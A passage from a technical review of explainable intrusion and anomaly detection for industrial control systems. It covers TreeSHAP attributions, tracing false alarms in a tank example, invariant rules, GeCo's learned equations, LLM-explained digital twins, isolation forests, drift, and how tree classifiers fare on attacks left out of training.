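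Their algorithm, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of the trees to avoid unnecessary calculations. Whether a record reaches a given leaf depends only on the signals tested on the way there. The tank tree doesn't test pump speed, so adding a pump's speed to the set of known signals doesn't change the output, and TreeSHAP doesn't need to calculate the output with and without it.

TreeSHAP goes down each tree once, handling all the sets of known signals together. The record follows its own branch when a node tests a known signal, and both branches when the signal is unknown, weighted by how many training records went each way. At each node, TreeSHAP tracks the proportion of sets that lead there, separately for each set size because the fraction in the formula depends on size. At a leaf, it removes the signals on the path one at a time to calculate how much each contributed to reaching that leaf.

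If the deepest path has D tests, each leaf has at most D signals to remove, and each removal takes at most about D steps. The number of steps therefore grows with D² for one leaf and with TLD² for T trees with up to L leaves each. Direct calculation takes time proportional to TLM2ᴹ, where M is the number of signals in the plant. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and 5 levels, in a plant with 50 signals, TLD² is 80,000 and TLM2ᴹ is about 2 × 10²⁰.

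This version of TreeSHAP uses the training records as its background. In the tank example, where a tenth of the training records are attacks, the baseline is 0.10 and the scores are 0.56 for the level and 0.24 for the valve. Another version lets the user choose the background records. With the attack-free records, it gives the scores of 0.60 and 0.28 calculated above. A utility should know which version its detector uses, because the choice of background can change the scores.

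Tolay timed the algorithm on an ordinary PC. Explaining one record took 0.13 seconds with the 150-tree forest. Explaining 5,000 records took 701 seconds with the forest, 5.6 seconds with the single tree, and only 1.5 seconds with a model of 300 boosted trees built with XGBoost. The boosted trees were probably faster partly because they had at most 8 levels, compared with 20 in the forest. Even with the forest, the algorithm could explain about seven records a second, enough for a plant that records its state once a second. Most plants would only need to explain the alarms, but then an attack that the detector misses would get no explanation.

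### What an exact attribution is exact about

TreeSHAP is exact in that it calculates the formula without sampling or approximating the model. Tolay checked this for XGBoost on 50 records, and the attributions added up to the model's output to within five millionths. For boosted trees, that output is normally the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of an attack. A score of 0.6 for the level then means a contribution of 0.6 to the log-odds, rather than the 60 percentage points it means for the tank tree.

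Tolay adds that numerical agreement does not show that an attribution identifies a cause. *Explainable correlation-based anomaly detection for Industrial Control Systems* makes the same distinction, describing explanations as concerning "the model's causal effects, not the domain's causal effects". The score of 0.60 for the tank's level describes how the tree responds to a reading above 800 millimetres, so it would be the same if a broken sensor gave that reading in an empty tank.

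So TreeSHAP avoids Rudin's criticism of explanations that imitate a model, but her worry that people will mistake a statement about the model for one about the world still fully applies.

An exact attribution can also change when the record changes slightly. Tolay made small changes to 100 records, kept only the changes that left the detector's decision the same and its confidence nearly the same, and compared the five highest-scoring features before and after. On a scale where 1 means the same five features, the forest averaged 0.89, the single tree 0.87 and XGBoost 0.78. The forest's scores also changed less than the tree's. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to act on the ranking, but the forest's attributions changed about three times as much for attacks, where operators need them most, as for benign traffic.

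### The whole model and a single alarm

Random forest software usually provides a different ranking, which adds up how much each signal's tests reduce the Gini impurity during training. In the tank tree, the level test lowers the impurity of the whole recording from 0.18 to 0.10, a drop of 0.08. The valve test lowers it from 0.50 to 0.18 within the high-level fifth of the records, a weighted drop of 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064. The level therefore gets 56 per cent of the total importance and the valve 44 per cent.

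Unlike these percentages, an attribution can differ from record to record. When the level is low and the valve is open, as in half the background records, the tree outputs 0, and the Shapley values are −0.10 for the level and 0.08 for the valve. The low level reduces the output, while the open valve by itself would raise it. An operator who looked only at the model's overall importances would check the level first after every alarm, whatever had caused it.

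The difference matters most for signals that are rarely important. In their model of mortality risk, Lundberg and colleagues found that some medical measurements had little importance overall but a very large effect for a few people. Similarly, a plant might have a chlorine sensor that matters in only one attack out of thirty, which would rank near the bottom overall but should rank at the top for that attack. The credit that impurity-based importance gives a signal also depends on the order in which the tree tests the signals, so it has the same flaw as the method that gave different scores to two identical valves.

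A model may perform almost as well without a signal that has high overall importance. In Tolay's XGBoost model, the built-in importance was heavily concentrated on one feature, Number, which had a median of 10 in benign traffic and 100 in attacks. Retraining without it lowered the F1 score only from 0.985597 to 0.985574, evidently because other features contained nearly the same information.

### Tracing a false alarm

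Suppose the tank has two level transmitters. The controller uses one, and the detector uses the other so that it stays independent of the controller. Over several weeks the detector's transmitter drifts until it reads 820 millimetres, while the controller's transmitter correctly reads 600. The tank is still filling, so the controller keeps the valve open. The detector receives a high level reading and an open valve signal, and raises an alarm with an output of 0.90.

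The attribution gives the level 0.60 and the valve 0.28, so the engineer starts with the level. She compares the two transmitters, which differ by 220 millimetres. Someone may have falsified either reading, so she measures the water directly and gets 600 millimetres, which shows that the detector's transmitter is wrong. Its history shows a slow rise over weeks rather than a sudden jump, which makes a fault more likely than an attack. Finally, she replaces 820 with 600 in the record and runs the detector again. The output falls to 0, which confirms that this reading alone produced the alarm.

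The remedy is to recalibrate the transmitter. Labelling the false alarm as normal and retraining the detector would be a mistake. The leaf for a high level and an open valve contains 100 training records, 90 of them attacks. Adding 100 records from the drifting transmitter, labelled normal, would lower the share of attacks to 90/200, or 0.45. The detector would then raise no alarm when somebody forced the valve open on a full tank.

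A false alarm can also come from wrong labels in the training data, in which case there is nothing to repair in the plant. Suppose someone left the attack label on for several minutes after an attack had ended and the valve had closed. Of the 100 training records with a high level and a closed valve, 60 now carry the attack label instead of 10, and the detector raises an alarm with an output of 0.60 whenever the tank is full. The attribution is 0.56 for the level and −0.08 for the valve, so the closed valve slightly reduced the output. This time the transmitters agree, the water really is at 820 millimetres, and the valve is closed, as it should be.

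The engineer therefore looks for the training records most similar to the alarm, measuring similarity by the number of trees in which a record ends up in the same leaf as the alarm. Many of these records are labelled as attacks but come from the minutes after the attack had stopped. The right remedy here is to correct the labels and retrain the forest.

An alarm may also come from a rare but normal state, when the sensors and the labels are both right. Before shutting off the supply for repairs, staff might hold the valve open by hand to fill the tank above its usual level. The detector's output is 0.90 and the attribution is 0.60 and 0.28, the same as with the drifting transmitter. Staff can tell the two cases apart only by checking the transmitters, which agree here, and the work log, which explains the open valve. Retraining on these records would make the detector less sensitive to attacks,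 because planned filling and an attack look the same in its two signals. The detector needs another signal, such as a switch that staff set during manual work, and some normal records of that state. An attacker who can falsify the switch could then hide an attack, so the switch should not be on the same network as the controller.

The attribution narrows the search in all three cases but never identifies the cause. The trace works because the plant has a second transmitter, someone who can measure the water, and a work log. Without those, the engineer would know only that the detector reacted to a high level reading.

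Lundberg and colleagues showed in a hospital that a related method finds real faults in data. They trained a model on one year of data to predict how long medical procedures would take, then ran it on the next three years. They attributed the model's error, rather than its output, to its inputs. When they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms, the total error looked normal, but the error attributed to one of the rooms changed visibly at the moment of the swap. The method also revealed a temporary fault in the hospital's records system that nobody had noticed. A utility that recorded which alarms were false could do the same, and might notice a drifting transmitter before it caused many false alarms. It would have to investigate the alarms first, because calculating the error requires knowing the right answer.

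### Tree detectors with explanations on plant data

Few published detectors for industrial plants come with explanations. In *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS*, Skrodelis and Romanovs (2026) reviewed ten recent studies and found explanations in only two. Most studies of explainable detectors on process data report excellent detection scores but present the explanations without testing them.

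Khan, Aslam and colleagues (2022), in *A Proactive Attack Detection for Heating, Ventilation, and Air Conditioning (HVAC) System*, compared seven tree-based models on data from a simulated cooling system with 12 zones on three floors. The data contain 16 attacks, which change setpoints, freeze or shift sensor readings, or falsify control signals and commands. XGBoost did best, with an accuracy of 0.9998 and a recall of 0.9996, but its recall was 0.82 before they balanced the data by generating synthetic records of the rarer class. They report balancing the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so some test records may be near-copies of training records. The recall of 0.82 is therefore probably closer to what an operator could expect.

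Khan and colleagues used SHAP to rank the signals for the whole model and LIME to explain single records. LIME fits a simple model to the detector's behaviour near one record, so it is one of the imitations that Rudin criticised. The attacks took place in different zones and on different floors, so the researchers could have checked whether the explanations pointed to the right zone, but they do not report doing so.

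In *Enhancing Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems through Supervised Learning*, Bhatt, Kyada and colleagues (2024) used measurements from a test system that is safe to attack because it combines real control hardware with a simulated process. Models including a random forest reached an accuracy of 0.9795 and an area under the ROC curve of 0.9999, which is the chance that a random attack record gets a higher output than a random normal one. According to the abstract, explainable AI made the decisions transparent, but the abstract gives no figure for how often an explanation identified the manipulated measurement.

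The most instructive use of TreeSHAP is in *AquaSense-ICS* (Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati, 2026), which found a mistake in its own data. The study combined readings from a small water-monitoring station with a simulated distribution network. On the first version of the dataset, a forest of 200 trees graded water quality with an F1 score of 0.9967, averaged over the three grades. TreeSHAP assigned half of the total importance to the temperature of the air above the water and noisy copies of that reading. Humidity and a sensor for gases in the air brought the share to about 67 per cent. Anyone who knows the station would ask why water quality should depend on the air in the room. The grades had been computed from these same readings with fixed thresholds, and the forest had merely rediscovered the thresholds.

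Neji and colleagues conclude that attributions can be used to audit a dataset. That seems right, though they could also have found the error by reading the labelling rule, since all 28 inputs were either part of the rule or copies of its parts. The attributions explained water-quality grades, so they don't show whether TreeSHAP can trace an attack. When the researchers turned to detecting attacks and tested the forest on data from after the training period, it labelled every record normal, so there were no alarms to explain.

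A fourth study infers more about an attack from an explanation than the explanation supports. In *Demystifying Cyberattacks*, Paul, Vijayshankar and Macwan (2024) took data from an emulated solar power system and altered random values, either multiplying them by a number such as five or deleting them. XGBoost classified the records with an accuracy that rounds to 1.00, though the researchers warn that a near-perfect score may indicate overfitting or data leakage. They explained two records with LIME. In one, a power forecast pushed the output strongly towards "attack" while three other signals pushed it towards "normal", and the researchers inferred that nobody had manipulated those three. That doesn't follow, because a model can fail to detect that a signal was manipulated. Their program had stored the position of every altered value, so they could have checked whether the three signals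 were among them.

When a detector's inputs don't measure the physical process, there may be no plant component to check an attribution against. In *Explainable AI-Driven Threat Detection and Response for Industrial IoT*, Khandan, Beyazgul and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest on network traffic and device logs and reported an accuracy of 97 per cent. The forest's most important features included the type of network service and how often a processor switched between tasks. A security analyst may find these useful, but a plant engineer can't use them to work out which valve to inspect.

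*ShaTS* (2025) checked attributions against known attacks on the SWaT water treatment testbed, though its work isn't specific to tree models. During an attack on pump P102, ordinary SHAP correctly ranked the pump first, with 11.6 per cent of the total attribution. A variant designed for time series also ranked it first, with 82.1 per cent. During an attack on valve MV101, neither method ranked the valve among the top three signals. Both ranked the flow and level sensors from the same stage of the plant in the first two places, so an engineer following either ranking would have gone to the right part of the plant but checked the wrong instrument first.

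## The case for modelling normal operation instead of known attacks

Attack classifiers need labelled examples of attacks, which hardly any plant can supply. Recordings from another plant are a poor substitute because two industrial facilities are rarely identical, as Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues point out in *GeCos Replacing Experts*. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* that labelled data also soon become outdated as attackers change their methods. Many researchers therefore model normal operation, because every plant produces records of it.

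Researchers who model normal operation disagree about what kind of model to use. Some train neural networks to predict the plant's readings, while others prefer explicit rules and equations because a broken rule already shows which signals to check.

### Predicting the next reading of every signal

Fung and colleagues built networks that predict every signal in the next record from the last 50 records. The prediction error of signal j is sⱼ = (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)², where xⱼ is the observed value and x̂ⱼ is the predicted value. The detector raises an alarm when the average error over all signals passes a threshold. Training needs no labels because each prediction is compared with the actual next record in the data.

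Suppose the tank has three signals, each scaled so that its standard deviation is 1, and an attacker has frozen the level reading while the tank fills. The prediction is off by 0.6 for the level, 0.1 for the valve position and 0.2 for the outflow. The squared errors are 0.36, 0.01 and 0.04, and their average is about 0.14. This is above the threshold of 0.10, so the detector raises an alarm.

Fung and colleagues held back a fifth of the attack-free data and set the threshold so that 99.95 per cent of those records stayed below it. If a plant records its state every second, about 43 attack-free records a day would still exceed the threshold.

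The network can detect the frozen level, which looks normal in any single record, because its input covers 50 seconds. It also needs to relate the level to the valve. A model that predicts the level only from past levels would soon predict a flat level from a flat history, and its prediction error would disappear.

This advantage comes from the input more than from the network. A random forest could detect the frozen level too if someone added the change in level over the last 50 seconds as an extra signal. But they would have to guess in advance which changes matter, while a network can learn this from the data.

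### From prediction errors to a suspect signal

The simplest attribution ranks the signals by their prediction errors. In the example, it correctly puts the level first. The ranking takes no extra computation, but it can fail when the alarm comes late. Suppose an attacker falsifies the level reading to show a full tank while the tank is emptying. The controller keeps the inlet closed, the tank runs dry and the outflow stops. If the false level was plausible enough not to raise an alarm by itself, the outflow may have the largest error when the alarm comes. Fung and colleagues found raw-error ranking less accurate than earlier studies of a few attacks had suggested.

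A saliency map instead measures how much the total prediction error would change if an input changed slightly. For example, a model might predict the tank's level one minute ahead as L + 20v, where L is the current level in millimetres and v is 1 if the valve is open and 0 if closed. With the reading frozen at 1,200 and the valve open, the model predicts 1,220, and the squared error is (L + 20v − 1,200)² = 400. The derivative of this error is 2 × 20 = 40 with respect to L and 2 × 20 × 20 = 800 with respect to v, so the valve ranks first.

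However, detectors usually scale each signal by its standard deviation, which multiplies the derivative by that deviation. If the standard deviations are 300 millimetres for the level and 0.5 for the valve, the scores become 12,000 and 400, so scaling alone reverses the order and ranks the level first. Under either scaling, the derivative measures how sensitive the error is to a reading, and a correct reading can have a large derivative.

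Several variants are meant to make saliency maps more reliable. SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps from copies of the input with random noise added. Integrated gradients add up the derivatives along a path from a reference input to the actual one, and expected gradients repeat this with references drawn from the training data. Fung and colleagues found that none of these variants beat the plain saliency map on plant data.

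The methods above all need access to the inside of the network, but LIME and LEMNA need only its outputs. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the network on each and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. LEMNA, designed for security problems, fits a mixture of linear models, so it can follow a more curved response. It also pushes neighbouring inputs towards similar coefficients, which suits time series because successive readings of a level usually matter about equally.

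Both methods explain a single number, but these networks predict a value for every signal, so Fung and colleagues applied the methods only to the signal with the largest prediction error. This can work well when the alarm comes late. For the dry tank, LIME might trace the network's prediction of a normal outflow to the false level reading. But if the largest error belongs to a noisy sensor elsewhere in the plant, LIME will explain that sensor's prediction instead.

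### Can a network be made less opaque?

These attributions do not let an engineer check the network before installing it, the way she could check a small decision tree. A network's weights do not correspond to anything in the plant. Some supporters of neural networks reply that explaining each alarm is enough, and others that a better design can make the network itself easier to inspect.

Researchers at the University of Bristol took the first approach. According to Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, they added SHAP, LIME and other methods to two detectors for the SWaT water treatment testbed. One detector was a neural network, and the other was a statistical method. They could use integrated gradients only with the neural network, because gradients did not apply to the statistical method. The choice of detector can therefore limit which attribution methods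 are available.

*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* by Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) takes the second approach. Their network treats sensors and controllers as points in a graph and learns attention weights that set how much each point influences the prediction for another. An engineer can draw the strongest connections and compare them with the plant. But Koistinen and colleagues cite a warning from the designers of a similar detector that weights learned only from data may not match physical causes and so may mislead operators.

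One remedy is to limit the model to connections that exist in the plant. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, a project with Carnegie Mellon University, trains a graph model this way and reports detection comparable to leading methods with fewer parameters. The model then can't attribute an alarm to a link between two tanks that no pipe or controller connects, though it can still give too much weight to a link that does exist.

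Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019) raise another objection besides opacity. In *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, they argue that industrial data are too noisy for any threshold to separate normal from abnormal errors cleanly. An attacker can therefore falsify a reading in steps small enough to keep the error below the threshold. They propose checking instead for violations of rules that hold during normal operation.

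### Rules that should always hold

An invariant is a condition that holds whenever the plant works normally. For example, "if the inlet valve is open and the outlet pump is off, the level rises" holds provided the pump is the only way out. The rule has to include the pump because the level can fall while the valve is open if the pump drains the tank faster than it fills. If the detector finds this rule broken, the engineer knows to check the valve, the pump and the level sensor without needing an attribution method. A boundary check, such as "the level is below 2 metres", points to a single sensor.

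The broken rule doesn't show which of its signals is false, but other rules can help. If the plant also has a flow meter at the inlet, another rule might be that an open valve means water is flowing in. If that rule still holds, the valve is probably open, and the pump signal or the level reading is more likely to be false.

Engineers can write such rules from the plant's design, but this takes a lot of work, and the rules may be wrong. Wolsing and colleagues report that experts from Singapore's Public Utilities Board spent months trying to derive a model of SWaT and failed. Wolsing's team also collected 63 hand-written invariants for SWaT from earlier publications, but had to drop 16 because of frequent false alarms and 14 as duplicates.

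Feng and colleagues automated the task. Their program first turns each record into a list of conditions. For a pump, these are "on" and "off". For a sensor, the program sorts second-to-second changes into a few typical rates, such as filling, steady and draining. It also looks for the sensor readings at which valves and pumps switch, and uses them as thresholds.

The program then searches for conditions that always occur together. If σ(X) is the share of records in which all the conditions in X hold, "X implies Y" is an invariant when σ(X and Y)/σ(X) = 1. A rule that holds only by coincidence would cause false alarms later, so each rule must also cover enough records. But a single minimum for all rules could also exclude valid rules about a pump that runs only 5 per cent of the time. Feng and colleagues therefore set each rule's minimum as a fraction of the share of records in which its rarest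 condition holds. With a fraction of 0.5, a rule whose rarest condition is that pump running must hold in more than 2.5 per cent of all records. They also set a fixed minimum for all rules to exclude conditions that hardly ever occur.

They tried this on the WADI water distribution testbed, which has 67 sensors and 36 actuators. They derived 22 rules from the design drawings with the help of the system's operators. The program found 3,259 rules in 12 days of attack-free data, even with settings that allowed at most one false alarm in 10,000 records on two further days. Many of these rules connect distant parts of the plant, which people rarely think to do. But nobody will read 3,259 rules before installing the detector, and one false reading may break dozens of them at once.

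Mined rules also depend on how the program turns continuous readings into conditions. If a threshold is slightly off, a small manipulation may not change any condition. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports that researchers at RWTH Aachen University list this conversion as one of three weaknesses of industrial detectors. Another difficulty is that a controller may interpret the same reading differently depending on its current state. In *SAIN*, Abbas, Ozmen and colleagues propose invariants that account for this state to make detection more sensitive.

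### GeCo's readable equations

Wolsing and colleagues' detector, GeCo, learns an equation for each signal instead of yes-or-no rules, so it doesn't need to convert readings into conditions. Each equation predicts a signal from its previous value and up to three other signals. GeCo tries every combination of these signals in two templates, one that adds their effects and one that multiplies them. It fits the coefficients to the attack-free data and keeps the equation with the smallest mean squared error.

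With at most two other signals, it found this equation for LIT101, the level sensor of SWaT's first tank:

next LIT101 = 1.0 × LIT101 + 0.192 × FIT101 − 0.197 × FIT201 + 0.009

FIT101 measures the flow into the tank and FIT201 the flow out. Without any flow, the level stays almost the same. The coefficients for the two flows are about equal, as they should be, because both convert a flow into a change of level in the same tank. An equation like this would not raise an alarm on the hot afternoon either, because it includes the outflow.

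GeCo adds up the prediction errors over time, separately for each signal:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + |xₜ − x̂ₜ| − δ)

Here δ is the mean error in training plus one standard deviation, so ordinary noise mostly cancels out. GeCo raises an alarm when C passes a threshold based on its highest value in training. In one SWaT attack, the level reading rose by an extra millimetre every second. With a δ of 0.6 millimetres and a threshold of 8, both invented for this example, C would grow by 0.4 a second and reach the threshold after 20 seconds. An attacker who kept every error below δ would avoid detection, so noisy signals, which have a larger δ, leave more room for manipulation.

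Each signal has its own sum and threshold, so every alarm belongs to one signal. In another SWaT attack, the attacker set the pressure meter DPIT301 to a high value. GeCo raised alarms for that meter and for the level sensor of the next tank. An engineer who plotted the predicted and measured values would see the pressure reading far above its prediction. She should also check the other signals in the equation, since a false flow reading can make a correct level look wrong. Wolsing and colleagues found that GeCo's alarms were usually at or close to the manipulated signal.

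The learned equations also cover more of the plant than hand-written rules. GeCo detected 86 per cent of the SWaT attacks, compared with 53 per cent for a detector made from the 33 remaining invariants, with a similar number of false alarms. Experts can still improve GeCo by adding formulas. In another testbed, hot water flows into a tank, and neither template describes how the temperature changes. After the researchers added the formula for mixing two liquids, GeCo found the right signals and coefficients by itself.

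The main drawback is training time. For n signals, t templates and up to three other signals per equation, GeCo fits t × n × [1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6] equations. This gives 1.77 million equations for SWaT's 48 signals and 73.87 million for WADI's 122. Training took 15.1 hours for SWaT and 46.9 days for WADI on a machine with 128 processor threads. A plant with 1,000 signals would need about 4,500 times as many equations as WADI. Wolsing and colleagues suggest searching only among components that are close together, but they warn that such human guidance may miss relations nobody expected.

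### Digital twins with written explanations

A traditional digital twin is a simulation that runs alongside the plant and receives the same commands. A gap between the simulated and measured values can raise an alarm. Woo and colleagues note that detailed twins are expensive to build and to update whenever the plant changes. Three detectors from 2026 are called digital twins in a looser sense. They compare the plant's data with rules or learned ranges instead of running a physical simulation, and a language model writes an explanation.

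*Detect First, Explain Later* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) uses hand-written constraints, such as "an open valve increases the flow" and "the inflow roughly matches the change in level". The detector scores how badly the plant breaks each constraint and tracks how long the violation lasts. It failed completely without this tracking. A language model, GPT-5-mini, receives the list of broken constraints and must cite them by number in its explanation, but it has no influence on the alarm.

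This is a sensible division of labour. If an explanation attributes an alarm to a stuck valve and cites a constraint about the valve and the flow, an operator can look up the constraint and check both signals. The language model can make an alarm easier to understand and suggest likely causes, but its only information about the plant is what the constraints captured.

Kampourakis and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write the constraints, but argue that the work depends mainly on how many different kinds of equipment a plant has, because engineers can reuse the same constraint for every tank with an inlet valve. Much of the information is already in piping diagrams, controller programs and alarm settings. The argument is convincing for a waterworks with 40 similar tanks, but less so for a chemical plant where every vessel is different. Even similar tanks may need different limits.

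Woo and colleagues avoid most of this work by learning the normal ranges from data. For each sensor and each combination of valve and pump states, their program describes short stretches of data by 13 features, including the average, the trend and the variability. It groups similar stretches and stores the range of each feature, excluding the highest and lowest 0.5 per cent of values. A language model then summarises each group in a sentence, for example that the level should rise steadily while a certain valve is open. During operation, a fixed check compares new data with the ranges, and another language model explains the result. When no group clearly matches the data, this model also helps decide whether they are abnormal. Its errors could therefore cause a false alarm or a missed attack, a risk that doesn't arise with the constraints.

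*Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs*, also by Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), replays recorded SWaT data in 30-second windows. Hand-written heuristics look for four patterns: a falsified reading, a valve forced to switch, a slowly drifting sensor and several frozen sensors. These heuristics are closer to a list of known attacks than to a model of normal operation. The language model judges a window only when no heuristic matches, and a filter rejects physically implausible answers. The detector found all four attacks in its main test without a false alarm, but the attacks were of the same four types that the heuristics describe, and the test covered about 1,400 of SWaT's 449,920 records.

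### Trees that need no attack labels

Decision trees don't have to learn from attacks either. The best-known alternative is the isolation forest, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced in 2008. It works because a few random tests can often separate an unusual record from the rest.

To grow a tree, the program takes a small random sample of records, often 256. It picks a signal at random, then a random threshold between that signal's lowest and highest values in the sample. It splits the records at the threshold and repeats this in each group until every record is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. Suppose the levels in the sample lie between 800 and 1,800 millimetres, except for one faulty reading of 2,800. If the program picks the level for the first split, the threshold has a 50 per cent chance of falling between 1,800 and 2,800, which would isolate the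 faulty reading. A typical record takes many more splits to isolate.

The anomaly score of a record is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of tests needed to isolate it and c is the number expected for an average record, about 10.2 for a sample of 256. A record that takes 10.2 tests has a score of 0.5, and one that takes only 4 has a score of 0.76. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

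TreeSHAP can explain these alarms because h, like the output of a random forest, is an average over trees. Suppose a typical record takes 10 tests to isolate and the record behind the alarm takes 4. The Shapley values might be −5 for the level and −1 for the valve, which add up to the difference of −6. The signal with the most negative value did most to make the record easy to isolate, so the engineer would check the level first.

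The isolation forest would miss the frozen level because a level of 1.2 metres with an open valve is common and takes many tests to isolate. To catch it, someone would have to add the recent change in level as another signal, as with a random forest. Because the isolation forest trains only on normal data, it also can't measure how far a reading is above the normal range. If no reading in the sample exceeds 1,800 millimetres, no threshold does either, so readings of 1,801 and 2,800 follow the same path through every tree and get the same score. A simple boundary check would distinguish them.

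In *Detect First, Explain Later*, an isolation forest raised 328 false alarms on one dataset and 127 on another, compared with 4 and 21 for the hand-written constraints. The isolation forest was only a baseline, so more effort might have improved its results.

An ordinary random forest can also model normal operation. It can be trained to predict each signal from the others and their recent values, with the prediction error monitored as in a neural network detector. Alternatively, it can be trained to distinguish real records from artificial "abnormal" ones, created by shuffling each signal separately to break the relations between signals. If a valve and a pump are always on or off together, and each is on half the time, about half of the shuffled records might have them in opposite states. The forest would learn to raise an alarm for this combination without any recorded attacks, and TreeSHAP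 could trace the alarm to the valve and the pump.

### When normal operation changes

All these detectors assume that the training data contain no attacks and that the plant will keep behaving the same way. A few attacks in the training data may do little harm. When Wolsing and colleagues added two attacks to GeCo's training data, its F1 score fell by an average of four percentage points across four datasets.

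Changes in normal operation are a bigger problem. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) combined the prediction errors of each of five detectors into one score, taking account of how much the errors normally vary. It set a threshold that 1 per cent of the training records exceeded. In SWaT's test period, 78 to 80 per cent of normal records exceeded the threshold for four neural detectors, compared with 1.3 per cent for GeCo. The detectors' own alarm rules are different, but these results show how far the networks' errors had moved without any attack. GeCo may have coped better because an equation for a tank still holds when demand changes, although the paper did not establish the cause.

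If a detector regularly updates its reference for normal operation, a long attack can become part of that reference. Shi and colleagues recalculated the normal errors every hour from recent data, pausing when there were many alarms, and tested this on 15 combinations of detector and dataset. Updating made all eight combinations whose original reference still fitted the data worse at separating attacks from normal operation, and improved four of the other seven. Updating only those seven gave the best average result, but the researchers chose them after looking at the whole recording, which an operator can't do.

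Drift also makes alarms harder to trace. If wear has changed a pump's flow since training, the prediction error for that flow may be large all day. During an attack on a tank, a ranking of raw errors could then put the worn pump first. An engineer can reduce this risk by comparing each signal's error with its errors over the past week, as long as the attack did not begin before then.

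## Do tree models detect attacks they were not trained on?

Tree-based attack classifiers mostly miss new kinds of attack, unless the attack resembles one in the training data. A tree gives every record the label of the training records on the same side of its thresholds, however different it is from them. For example, the tank's small tree raises an alarm when the level is above 800 millimetres and the inlet valve is open. If an attacker instead holds the valve shut until the tank is nearly dry, the level might fall to 100 millimetres, lower than in any training record. The tree sends that record down the branch for levels of 800 millimetres or less, to a leaf with 800 normal training records and no attacks, so it outputs 0. Averaging many trees doesn't solve this, because all the trees in a forest learn from the same attacks.

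### Leaving out one kind of attack at a time

Researchers have usually tested attack classifiers on the types of attack used to train them. Kus and colleagues showed how much this inflates the results. They used the gas pipeline dataset, which comes from a small plant with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. Its 35 types of attack fall into seven categories. For each category, the researchers trained a detector on all the data except that category, then measured its recall on the attacks they had left out. They tested a random forest, a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes) and a recurrent neural network, which processes messages in sequence.

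| Category left out of training | What the attacker does | Forest's recall on it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter commands | Changes settings such as the pressure setpoint | 2.2% |
| State commands | Puts devices into the wrong state | Below 30% |
| Denial of service | Overloads a device with invalid messages | Below 30% |
| Complex false readings | Manipulates the reported pressure | 55.8% |
| Function codes | Sends types of command that the plant never normally uses | About 100% |

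The forest's recall on parameter commands was 97.8 per cent when the training data included every category. Leaving out the two remaining categories, simple false readings and reconnaissance, lowered recall on them by between 16 and 52 percentage points.

The function-code attacks were easy to detect because they resemble reconnaissance attacks, which were still in the training data. Every Modbus message contains a function code, a number for the operation it requests, such as reading or writing a value. Both kinds of attack use codes that never occur in the pipeline's normal traffic, so a threshold on that number can catch both. When Kus and colleagues trained detectors on a single category, a forest trained on either of these two also detected the other. So even the recall of nearly 100 per cent came from overlap with known attacks, and a simple list of permitted codes would work just as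 well.

Parameter commands offer no such shortcut, because the attacker sends an ordinary write command with a harmful value, and the 12 attacks in this category change several different parameters. Most of them come in pairs that change the same parameter, and training on one attack helped detect the other in its pair but not the rest. When the researchers left only one of the 12 attacks out of training, recall usually did not fall much because the other attack in the pair was still in the training data. This fits the way trees are trained. If no training attack changes a parameter, testing that parameter hardly lowers the impurity, so the tree is unlikely to include that test.

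False readings show a similar pattern. Two of the attacks that send random pressure values use impossible ones, such as 6.9 × 10³¹, while a third mostly stays within the normal range, such as 7.52. Detectors trained on the impossible values did not recognise the plausible ones, but a forest trained on the plausible values detected many of the impossible ones.

The other two models also did poorly on attacks left out of their training. When the researchers left out state commands, the neural network's recall on them fell from 90.3 to 6.3 per cent. The support vector machine did 8 to 20 points better than the other models on the three hardest categories but caught only 54.1 per cent of function-code attacks. Kus and colleagues conclude that all three models work much like signature detectors, which look for known attacks. The main cause therefore seems to be training on attacks rather than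 using trees.

These figures are for individual messages, so a detector with a recall of 2.2 per cent could still notice more than 2.2 per cent of attacks. If each message independently had a 2.2 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, an attack of 50 messages would have a 67 per cent chance of setting off at least one. But messages from one attack resemble each other, so the detector is more likely to miss them all than this calculation suggests. The evidence comes from network traffic in one small plant, and detectors that use only process data may behave differently.

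A later experiment by Wolsing and colleagues on the same data suggests that forests also generalise poorly within a type of attack. They trained the forest on all the normal messages and varied the number of attack messages. Recall fell from 0.987 with about 48,000 attack messages to about 0.44 with 5,000. Three examples were enough for one attack with an unusual function code, but for an attack that falsifies sensor readings, recall kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of examples, as if the forest were memorising them.

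### How a random split hides the problem

Data leakage occurs when a model gets information during training or testing that it would not have in use. A common cause is splitting a recording at random. Suppose an attack on the tank lasts ten minutes, the plant records its state every second, and a random split puts 80 per cent of the records in the training set and 20 per cent in the test set. For a typical test record, the chance that both neighbouring seconds are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. In the other 96 per cent of cases, the model has trained on a record from one second earlier or later, which is nearly identical and has the same label. The test then measures whether the model can recognise an attack after training on most of it.

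Neji and colleagues found three leaks in tests on AquaSense-ICS, their water-monitoring dataset. With a random split of one version of the data, a forest that graded water quality, rather than detecting attacks, reached a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) of 0.9998. One reason for the score, also seen in the TreeSHAP analysis of the first release, is that eight of the inputs determined the grades and the rest were altered copies. A single decision tree with only those eight inputs was 99.47 per cent accurate. Neighbouring records were also nearly identical, so a method that takes a vote among the five most similar training records reached 0.983. Finally, the original run included a label for attacks among its inputs.

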